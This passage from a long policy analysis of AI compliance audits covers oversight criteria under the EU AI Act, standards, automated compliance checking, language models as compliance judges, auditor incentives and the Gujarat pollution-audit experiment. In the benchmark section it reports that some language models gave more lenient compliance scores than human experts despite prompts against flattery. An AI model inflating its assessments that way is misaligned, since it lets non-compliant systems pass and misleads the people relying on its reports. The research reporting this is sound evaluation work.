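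The oversight duty is much harder to turn into a testable criterion. A sensible reading is that somebody should catch the tool's mistakes before an applicant loses an interview because of them. The auditor might limit the scope to the 820 rejections, since those applicants have the most to lose, but must still choose what to measure. Reading time is easy to get from the log, but a recruiter can leave an application open without reading it. The share of recommendations that the recruiter overrules is equally easy to find, but a low share may only mean that the tool is good, and a recruiter with a target to meet may overrule it at random.

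A better method is to plant mistakes. The auditor could add 40 invented applications that the tool has wrongly rejected to the recruiter's queue and count how many rejections she overturns. Suppose she overturns 30, or 75%. The law doesn't set a pass mark, so the auditor could give the same 40 applications to experienced recruiters with plenty of time and compare the results. Her 30 looks respectable if they overturn 32, but not if they overturn all 40. The auditor would still be assuming that lawmakers wanted oversight about as good as an unhurried expert's, when they may have wanted more or less. The evidence should also include logs from ordinary weeks, because a recruiter who suspects a test will read more carefully.

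In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate all the high-risk duties in this way. They group the duties under eleven headings, divide each into smaller requirements and attach checks to them. Some checks are "controls", which examine procedures and safeguards, and others are "tests", which measure how the system behaves, such as its fairness across protected groups. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, including one that confirms a human operator can take over at any time. The recruiter who spends four seconds on each application would pass that check, since her "reject" and "overrule" buttons both work. Buscemi and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive and expect others to divide the duties differently, so an auditor could add the planted mistakes as a test.

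### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), used the term "open texture" for the way general words have clear cases and unclear ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids a toy car with an electric motor. Hart did not think better drafting could eliminate unclear cases, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. "Adequate" is an extreme example of open texture, but "notify" and "assess" have unclear cases too.

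Lawyers have methods for narrowing such words. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses three to interpret commitments for developers of general-purpose AI: literal (the ordinary meaning of the words), systematic (the surrounding text and related law), and teleological (the purpose of the provision). The same methods help interpret the AI Act's requirement that overseers have "the necessary competence". The ordinary meaning is of little help, but under the Act's separate article on human oversight, overseers should understand a system's limits and be able to override it. A recruiter who doesn't know that the tool misreads career breaks therefore lacks some of the necessary competence, though how much she needs to know is still uncertain.

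An employer can meet a criterion for human oversight and still breach the legal duty behind it. If the criterion is that a recruiter keeps each application open for at least 30 seconds, she can meet it by looking at her phone while each one is open. Even a mathematical proof that every application stayed open for 30 seconds wouldn't show that the oversight was adequate.

An employer can also meet the legal duty but fail the criterion. Suppose an applicant's email address bounces, so the employer telephones her and explains the tool before it scores her application. The employer has notified her, assuming the law allows notice by telephone, but fails the criterion because the mail log has no delivered notice. Or the recruiter might discuss each difficult application with a colleague for ten minutes and then spend four seconds recording the decision.

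An auditor can't get rid of these mismatches but can make them less harmful. When a criterion isn't met, the auditor should find out why before reaching a negative conclusion. The auditor should also report problems the criteria don't cover, and state the criteria in full so that a court or regulator can disagree with them.

### Where criteria come from

Auditors can usually take at least some of their criteria from existing sources. In the EU, the criteria with the most legal weight are harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this arrangement to European product safety rules, which the AI Act follows more closely than it follows data protection law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and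 lists those that pass in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Companies can also prove compliance without following the standard.

The presumption is a practical answer to open texture. It protects a company that relied on the standard in good faith from having to argue over the law's wording, though it doesn't guarantee that the standard captures the law perfectly.

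The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it took legal effect on October 14, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CMS, a law firm that analysed the draft, says the standard turns Article 17 into controls for governance, documentation and evidence that an organisation can put in place and audit.

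In the hiring example, this helps the vendor more than the employer. The vendor can use EN 18286 to show that it manages changes to its software properly, and doing so might have prevented the unannounced switch to version 4. But the standard doesn't specify how long a recruiter should spend on an application. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks in a larger set that will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. That set is late, and *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional steps, taken that October, to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. These include a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

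There is also a question of who should write standards that are almost laws. A nongovernmental organisation complained that the Commission had not done enough to make this private process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found no maladministration in a decision of November 25, 2026. The Ombudsman judged that the Commission does review the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

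Auditing standards, by contrast, mostly explain how to judge a criterion and leave its content to others. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than the audit of past accounts, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. The 30-second rule for recruiters is reliable and easy to understand, but its relevance is doubtful. "The recruiter takes proper care" is relevant, but auditors could disagree about whether a recruiter meets it.

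If there is no suitable standard, the auditor writes the criteria. The auditor can then adapt them to the employer's process, as with the 40 planted applications, but two auditors may give the same employer different results, and an employer can shop around for the more lenient auditor. Publishing the criteria before the audit, or having a separate body such as ForHumanity write them, makes shopping around harder.

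### Auditing a company against its own rules

The safety frameworks of frontier developers are the most awkward source of criteria, because the company under audit wrote them. Lawmakers still have some reason to accept this, since they don't know which test results should stop a release and the developer's engineers have at least thought about it. A published framework can also be much more specific than a statute.

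The trouble, as in Illinois, is that modest promises are easier to keep. Suppose developer A promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and developer B promises only to "consider" outside testing. A tests nine of its ten models. B considers outside testing at ten short meetings and never does any. An auditor will report a deviation at A and none at B, although A has been far more careful. If customers and journalists read only the auditor's conclusions, A's lawyers will probably suggest copying B's wording next year.

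A developer can also change its promises. If it drops outside testing from its framework in May, an auditor who works from the current version will miss that a model released in April without that testing broke the earlier version. The auditor needs every dated version and should compare each decision with the version in force when it was made.

Rules about what a framework must contain help to some extent. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show compliance with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe the assignment in their frameworks. The European Commission report adds a detailed checklist for this. An auditor can therefore fault a framework that puts nobody in charge of a risk. But a company can assign all four responsibilities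 and still tolerate a great deal of risk.

Auditors would do better to give separate conclusions on whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework is strict enough. The second conclusion needs a standard from outside the company, and there isn't yet a settled one for catastrophic risks. Until there is, auditors could at least compare each framework with those of competitors and point out where it commits the company to less.

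### Compliance as an algorithm

Some researchers want software to do most of this checking. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that manual compliance can't keep up with AI systems that combine dozens of models and keep changing before people can finish assessing them. The paper adds that manual compliance is expensive, citing one estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost.

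The proposal has two parts. An "Inspector" uses information about an AI system to check whether it complies with a regulation. If it finds a breach, it passes the details to a "Mechanic", which edits the system's data, code, model or documentation. The process repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. For example, if the Inspector finds too many errors in a training dataset, it identifies the dataset and the provision of Article 10 it violates, and the Mechanic corrects the records. For other breaches, the Mechanic might retrain the model on better data or make it "unlearn" something. If the two loop endlessly, the controlling software may have to pause the AI system.

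Marino and Lane require the Inspector's inputs to be comprehensive, concurrent and attestable. Comprehensive inputs cover everything that bears on compliance, including the system's intended use, which determines which rules apply. In the hiring case they would have to include the jobs board's list, or the Inspector would miss the 30 applicants just as the employer did. Concurrent inputs describe the system as it is now, so the Inspector would need to know about version 4 as soon as the vendor installed it. Attestable inputs can be checked for accuracy even when they come from an untrusted supplier. Marino and Lane say that assembling the inputs and keeping them current is technically feasible but hard in practice, and that verifying them remotely, without direct access, is an open problem.

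Like the PCAOB, Marino and Lane think that wrongly passing a system is worse than wrongly failing one, and the loop between the Inspector and the Mechanic makes wrong passes more likely. Suppose the Inspector wrongly accepts 5% of bad repairs, and the Mechanic makes 20 bad repairs. If the Inspector's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them is about 64%. A separate check at the end would help. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic, although an outside Inspector with limited access might give the Mechanic less information for its repairs.

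Nobody has yet built the complete system. Marino and Lane propose to test future versions on "snapshots" of AI systems that human experts have labelled as compliant or not. Each snapshot would include the system's training data, model weights, code and logs. They admit that real grey areas in compliance would be a serious problem for this idea, and such areas do exist, at least for words like "adequate". The approach also suits some duties better than others. For example, a Mechanic could repair the connection to the jobs board within seconds, but it can't make a recruiter pay attention.

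### How well language models judge compliance

A language model is an obvious candidate for the Inspector because it can read both the law and the documents. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) measures how closely such models agree with human experts about compliance with the AI Act. People with legal training and ten language models rated the same examples on a numerical scale, and the paper compares each model's scores with the median human score.

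The researchers reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The lowest result was 0.624, for OpenAI's o3 mini, and the highest was 0.863, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores differed from the human median by an average of 0.458 points. These are good results, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. More worryingly, some models gave higher compliance scores than the experts did, even though the researchers had written the prompts to discourage flattery and easy agreement. Errors in this direction are more harmful than the reverse, because they let non-compliant systems pass.

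Agreement with the experts' median score shows only that a model can predict what a typical expert would say about the material it is given, not that the experts were right or the material was true. Marino and Lane point out that existing language-model checkers work only from text, such as technical documentation and logs. The employer's policy on human review describes a trained recruiter with the power to overrule the tool, so a model that reads the policy may well give it a high score, even if the employer doesn't follow it.

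Precise rules cause fewer arguments than vague terms like "adequate", but language models still make mistakes applying them. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial paperwork, with three setups per model and three repeats of every task. One task was to classify clients under MiFID II, an EU law that gives ordinary "retail" clients more protection than professional ones. The models were right about 89% of the time, compared with 100% when they only had to copy fixed details out of a document. Asking the models to check their own work raised classification accuracy only slightly, from 88.5% to 89.6%. The study was small, had a single author, and mostly used invented documents that were tidier than real ones, so 89% may overstate how accurate these models would be on real documents.

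Ahuja's most instructive result came from an accidental error in his answer key. One invented client fell just below all three of the law's size thresholds and should have counted as retail, but the key had the client above them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. The study's automated checks all passed, and Ahuja noticed the error only because the result looked implausible. He can now recalculate the keys that depend on arithmetic, but says there is no independent way to verify those that depend on legal judgment. Anyone who builds the benchmark that Marino and Lane want will have the same difficulty verifying every label for "adequate".

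For now, language models seem most useful for deciding what a person should read first. When Ahuja required the models to cite their sources and state their confidence, a human reviewer needed to check only about 49% of the output, and undetected errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 cases. An auditor could use a model this way to search 1,000 hiring files for missing notices, then read the doubtful files personally.

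### When to write a precise rule

A precise rule, such as one requiring notice to arrive 10 business days in advance, lets an employer set up its software once. Different auditors will reach the same answer, and an employer will find it hard to pressure an auditor into a favourable reading when only one reading is plausible. Precise rules are also cheap to check by computer, so small companies can afford the checks and can discover a breach before it affects many people.

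The case for leaving a standard open is that people adapt to rules. Once recruiters know that 30 seconds is enough, many will spend exactly 30 seconds, even on applications that deserve ten minutes. A fixed rule can also stop making sense when the technology changes. If next year's tool summarises each CV in two lines, 30 seconds may be plenty to read the summary but far too little to find out what it omitted.

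The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, because somebody works out its content in advance rather than in each case. Rules are therefore better when the same situation comes up often. Employers send thousands of similar notices, so the duty to send them should have a precise rule. Decisions to release a frontier model despite a worrying test result are rare and differ each time, so a precise rule is a poor way to govern the decision itself, but one could still require the developer to record its reasons before the release.

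Human oversight of hiring falls in between. Recruiters make similar decisions every day, but nobody has found a number that reliably distinguishes a careful decision from a careless one. A reasonable compromise is to use a number to decide which recruiters to examine more closely. If a recruiter's typical reading time falls below 30 seconds, the auditor examines a sample of her decisions and talks to her, and she passes if she has a good explanation. The auditor also plants mistakes in the queues of recruiters whose times look fine, so a recruiter who keeps applications open without reading them can still fail.

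## What makes an auditor independent

A precise criterion achieves little if the auditor has a reason to misreport the result. In the hiring example, an auditor who finds 30 missing notices has to tell the employer, who pays for the audit and chooses next year's auditor. The employer doesn't need to offer a bribe or make a threat, because both sides know that an unfavorable report could lose the auditor future work.

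The pressure on an auditor depends on who appoints it, pays it and can dismiss it, what else it sells to the client, and who checks its work. Its rights to see evidence and publish findings also matter, but an auditor with full access can still choose not to report problems.

Who appoints the auditor matters even if every auditor is honest, because a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Stricter audit firms then lose work until they relax their standards or close, and audits become more lenient across the market.

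Credit ratings show why it matters who pays an auditor. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, but some agencies charge investors instead. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

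An auditor can earn more from selling other services to a client than from auditing it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for Enron. A critical audit would have put both sources of income at risk.

A client that can dismiss its auditor before the audit ends can suppress the auditor's findings. For example, an employer that learns of a finding about 30 notices could end the contract and hire a firm that takes a smaller sample. American public companies must disclose a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one, which makes findings harder to suppress.

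If nobody ever repeats the auditor's work, though, a false report carries very little risk, however carefully the law handles the rest.

### When honesty pays

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose an auditor has found a violation. If it reports the violation, the client leaves. If it signs a false clean report, it keeps the client's future fees, worth V. A second party repeats the measurement with probability q (a back-check) and discovers the lie, which costs the auditor L in fines, lost clients and anything else that follows. The auditor's expected gain from lying is

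V − qL,

so honesty pays when qL > V.

If an auditor has a 20% chance of being caught for wrongly giving a clean report, deterring it requires a penalty of more than five times the future fees it would keep by doing so. For a client worth $100,000 in future fees, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000. If the client can't choose its auditor, a clean report no longer helps the auditor keep the work. The fees at stake then fall towards zero, and a modest penalty is enough.

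The model implies that auditors with few clients must be back-checked more often to make honesty profitable. Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value, and its worst possible penalty is losing them all. L is then at most nV, so honesty is more profitable only if q is greater than 1/n. The back-check rate must be above 5% for an auditor with 20 clients and above 25% for one with four. Few companies are large enough to fall under Illinois's audit law, so a firm that specialises in frontier developers may well have four clients or fewer.

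All of this depends on several assumptions, including that an auditor who reports honestly always loses the client. If that happens only half the time, the expected gain from lying is half as large, and so is the penalty needed to prevent it.

The model also assumes that back-checks are never wrong. Suppose instead that a back-check exposes a false report with probability d, but wrongly condemns an honest one with probability f. Honesty then pays when

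q(d − f)L > V.

With q at 0.2, d at 0.8 and f at 0.2, L has to exceed 8.3 times V. Wrong condemnations are a real danger with software because it can change between the audit and the back-check. If the vendor replaces version 3 with version 4 in that time, the two sets of results may differ even though both parties measured correctly. The back-checker therefore needs access to the same version and logs as the auditor.

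The basic model leaves out the cost of doing an honest audit. If an auditor can save C by inventing its results, honesty pays only when qL > V + C. Random assignment can bring V close to zero but doesn't affect C, so an auditor with no reason to please the client may still have a reason to skip the work. Bribes add to the gain from lying in the same way.

Finally, the auditor in the model is one calculating person who knows the truth. In a large firm, the partner who runs an audit may depend on that client for most of her income, while her colleagues bear most of L. Arthur Andersen's L was about as large as it could be, since the firm collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, but this did not prevent the audit failure. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychological work by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.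 A penalty for lying won't deter an auditor who believes her mistaken report, though the prospect of a back-check might persuade her to look again.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

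The system had plenty of safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certificate.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At these prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

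Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the two regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
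- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these visits took place within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

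To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (a measure of how much they vary) to put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the back-checker agreed.

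Near the end of the second year, the same colleges back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits. The auditors had wrongly reported another 29% as within the limits. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checkers found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

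The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Auditors probably reported more truthfully under the new system because of its incentives, rather than because better auditors joined it. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system, though its expertise and reputation were the same in both places. The evidence is weaker when the comparison also takes the back-checks into account. Firms still reported more truthfully under the new system, but there was little data, and a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 12%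 of the time even if the system had no effect.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's enforcement record, which meant that truthful audits put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

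A few plants with extremely high readings account for part of the 0.21 reduction. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 but remained statistically significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

### What carries over to AI

The new system made all its changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. In the model, random assignment reduced V, the higher fee covered C, back-checks raised q and accuracy pay increased L. Duflo and colleagues think the changes work only in combination. For example, central pay without random assignment would leave plants free to look for a lenient auditor, and higher pay without back-checks would give auditors more money for the same invented numbers.

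Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for all these auditors at the same time, so another change that season could have contributed.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Under either system, about 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year.

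The result about factories may not fully apply to AI. The incentives look much the same, since the client of an AI auditor also chooses it, pays it and would prefer a favorable report, but the measurements are less alike. An engineer can resample the same waste pipe ten days later, and a second auditor can similarly check the notice duty by drawing 50 new applicants and looking for their notices. Selection rates are even easier to check because the records stay the same. But no instrument measures "adequate" oversight or substantial compliance, and a regulator that punished auditors for disagreeing about them would mostly punish honest ones. Back-checks should therefore concentrate on the factual findings beneath the overall judgment, such as how many planted mistakes the recruiter caught.

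### What the new laws require

The American laws on AI audits ban some of the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they still let companies choose and pay their own auditors, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

Under Illinois law, a developer chooses its auditor every year but cannot choose one if either party has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts that the people who worked on the report have.

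California's SB 813 has a similar rule on paying auditors that the state designates as independent verification organisations. In the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, these auditors may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company they assess, but payment may not depend on the outcome. The state agency must also consider whether an auditor depends on the client for its operations or management. The grounds it must consider for suspending or ending a designation include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and poor documentation.

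AB 1405, the California law that sets up a register of auditors, has the most detailed rules about an auditor's other relationships with its client. According to CalMatters, a registered auditor may not audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. A firm that helped design a developer's safety controls, for example, would not be allowed to audit them. The auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

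People who carry out the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. Because auditors know this, the prospect of a job can influence their reports even if they never discuss it with the client.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules too, provided they follow their own profession's rules. The law also protects an auditor's employees who report violations. This could make violations more likely to be discovered even without back-checks, since a junior analyst will probably know if her firm invented a result.

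| | Gujarat's new system | Illinois | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The parties | The parties |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer, regardless of results | The client, regardless of results | The client may pay "reasonable compensation" |
| Other relationships | No new rule | No financial interest in either direction | No operational or management dependence | No auditing of one's own work, limits on job moves |
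| Routine back-checks | 20% of readings | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Consequence for a bad auditor | Lower pay, possible loss of certificate | None in the audit clause | Possible loss of designation | Possible removal from the register |

The bans on results-based pay are sensible, but they only cover the current contract. An auditor in Illinois earns the same fee this year whether it praises or criticises the developer. But the developer can hire another auditor next year, so the auditor could still lose the future fees V. None of the three laws prevents the developer from switching.

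Illinois also does little to penalise auditors for false reports, because the penalties that Levi and colleagues describe fall on the developer. An auditor that signs a false report may face a lawsuit or prosecution under general law, or lose a professional licence if it has one, but the AI statute adds no further penalty. California's penalties are stronger, because an auditor can lose its designation or its place on the register. Their effect depends on how likely a false report is to be detected, though. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, and many still filed false reports.

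Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform's auditor must not have provided non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must commit not to provide any in the following 12. It also may not audit the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years or accept fees that depend on the result. These rules limit how much future business an auditor could lose by displeasing the platform, but an auditor with nine years left could still lose a lot of income.

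### Supervising and punishing auditors

In American accounting, a public-interest body supervises auditors. After Enron and other scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. An equivalent for AI would raise both q and L while still letting clients choose their own auditors.

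The PCAOB's inspectors mainly review how an auditor did its work and do not repeat the whole audit. This costs less than a back-check, which repeats the measurements, and it would probably have exposed the Gujarat auditors who never took a sample. It is less effective against an auditor who invents measurements and documents them carefully. A board overseeing auditors of AI systems could review most audits on paper and repeat the measurements in a few chosen at random.

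California's SB 813 once included a state commission that would have written standards for AI auditors and set the procedures for suspending or ending their registration, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped the commission from the bill.

Such a board must also be independent of the auditors. Fathom, which sponsored the 2025 version of SB 813, hoped to become one of the bodies that the bill would have given certification powers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. This is not improper, and would-be auditors often know the subject best, but they have an interest in rules that give them a lot of work and little scrutiny.

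Accreditation, in which an official body confirms that an auditor is competent, mainly keeps out people who can't do the work. It didn't ensure honesty in the Gujarat experiment, where every auditor was certified. Accreditation affects honesty only if auditors can lose it and somebody checks often enough to make that a real risk.

Liability would raise L directly. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, suggests that healthy independent evaluation may require holding auditors liable to some degree and giving researchers some protection from liability. This distinction makes sense because employers and the public rely on an auditor's signed conclusion, while a researcher who tests a system without being paid by its maker may mostly need protection from legal action by the maker.

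Liability works best for small harms. If a careless auditor passes a hiring tool that has wrongly rejected 200 people, a court can estimate their losses and the auditor or its insurer can pay. But Illinois's audits concern catastrophes that could cause billions of dollars in losses. A firm worth $20 million can't lose more than $20 million, so a larger claim doesn't change its incentives further. The firm might also decide that the fee isn't worth the risk and leave the market to less careful firms.

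Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer that might have to pay out has reason to check the auditor's work. Lawmakers could also limit liability to false statements and negligence, so that an auditor who did competent work but missed a new kind of failure doesn't go bankrupt. A fixed penalty for a false report, large enough to deter auditors but small enough for them to pay, would be easier to enforce than a claim for all the damage from a disaster.

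### Changing auditors regularly

Rotation rules limit how long an auditor can work for the same client. In the model, they should reduce V, because an auditor in its final permitted year has no future fees from that client to protect.

Gujarat's three-year limit evidently wasn't enough. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor could win work from other plants by gaining a reputation for leniency, so a firm in its last year at one plant still had a reason to please it. Even a two-thirds cut in V from rotation would have made little difference, because auditors expected almost no checks, and when q is close to zero, almost any V makes lying profitable.

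Replacing an auditor also means losing someone who understands the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings, such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a company's books. A frontier developer's training methods and internal controls may be at least as hard to learn. When Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms. Congress instead required the partners in charge to change every five years.

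For AI audits, a term of perhaps four or five years, during which the developer can't dismiss the auditor, seems better than a new auditor every year. The auditor has time to learn the developer's systems, and the developer can't punish it for an unfavorable first report. The developer also shouldn't choose the successor, because auditors hoping for the next appointment would then have a reason to seem agreeable.

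### Pooled money and a clearinghouse

Some proposals aim to remove the client's control over pay and appointment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund with separate management, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. To qualify, assessors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The plan also includes a list of approved evaluation methods that can change with the technology. Because funding alone isn't enough, it adds professional rules and structural checks, such as having a second person review the work.

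Paying assessors from a pooled fund does little to make them independent if each developer still picks its own assessor. An assessor's income still depends on being picked, so V is as large as before.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses this by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors and support them from industry fees, and the government would directly oversee the firms. Of the proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat system. It would still need back-checks, because an assigned auditor can save money by doing less.

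The main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditors could stop paying, and a clearinghouse that depends on a few large developers may worry about losing them. The future fees V would then influence the clearinghouse, even though they didn't influence the individual auditor. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to use the clearinghouse and pay its fees, as Illinois already requires them to have an audit.

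The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors. An administration that wanted to help or punish a particular developer could pressure the clearinghouse. Random assignment from a published list would leave less room for this than case-by-case matching.

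Insurers and business customers could also pay for audits. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier models. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees, and that demands from insurers and large customers could push developers towards audits even if no law requires them. An insurer loses money if it covers a dangerous model because of a false report, so it has more reason than the developer to want an accurate audit. But insurers and customers won't necessarily care about harm to people who can't sue.

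### Cost and scarce expertise

These reforms cost money. The new fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid, though much of the difference covered work that auditors had previously skipped. Duflo and colleagues estimate the total extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive. The July 2025 version of California's register of AI auditors would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year, not including any repeat measurements, according to an estimate in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis.

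Frontier developers can afford to pay for an audit and a share of the back-checks. A $2 million audit would take less than 0.4% of annual revenue at even the smallest company that Illinois's law covers. But an employer with 50 staff may stop using its hiring tool if it has to pay for both. It would be more sensible to back-check a small random sample of such employers' audits across the whole market, since each auditor has many clients and even a low rate can be enough.

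Expertise is a harder problem for frontier audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* says that demand for people who can put responsible AI practices into effect far exceeds supply, and recommends more investment in training. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. Conflict-of-interest rules strict enough to keep out auditors who may soon apply to the client for a job would also exclude some of the best-informed candidates.

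Random assignment is also less useful when there are few auditors. If only three firms can assess a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and two of them advise its developer, only the third can be assigned. The developer then knows who its auditor will be every year, and the auditor knows that it can't easily be replaced. The lack of alternatives may help the auditor stay independent, because the developer can't switch to another firm, but it also means that the regulator will hesitate to remove the auditor for poor work.

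The two markets therefore need different reforms. Many firms could learn to compare a list of applicants with a mail log, so a regulator could assign hiring auditors at random fairly soon. For frontier models, it would be easier to begin with back-checks, in which a small public team repeats a few of the most important tests each year without saying in advance which ones. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois's emergency management agency can charge large frontier developers pro rata fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Those fees could pay for back-checks without a new fund, though the legislature would probably have to add back-checks to the agency's duties.

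## What the auditor must be able to see and publish

The producer controls most of the evidence, so the terms of access limit what any audit can conclude. Even an auditor that nobody can bribe or dismiss can miss the 30 applicants who got no notice if the employer shows it only a policy document and a web page.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output, and white-box access covers the whole model and lets the auditor train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results. A compliance audit has to divide outside-the-box access more finely, because a policy,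 a mail log and a conversation with a recruiter are evidence for different claims.

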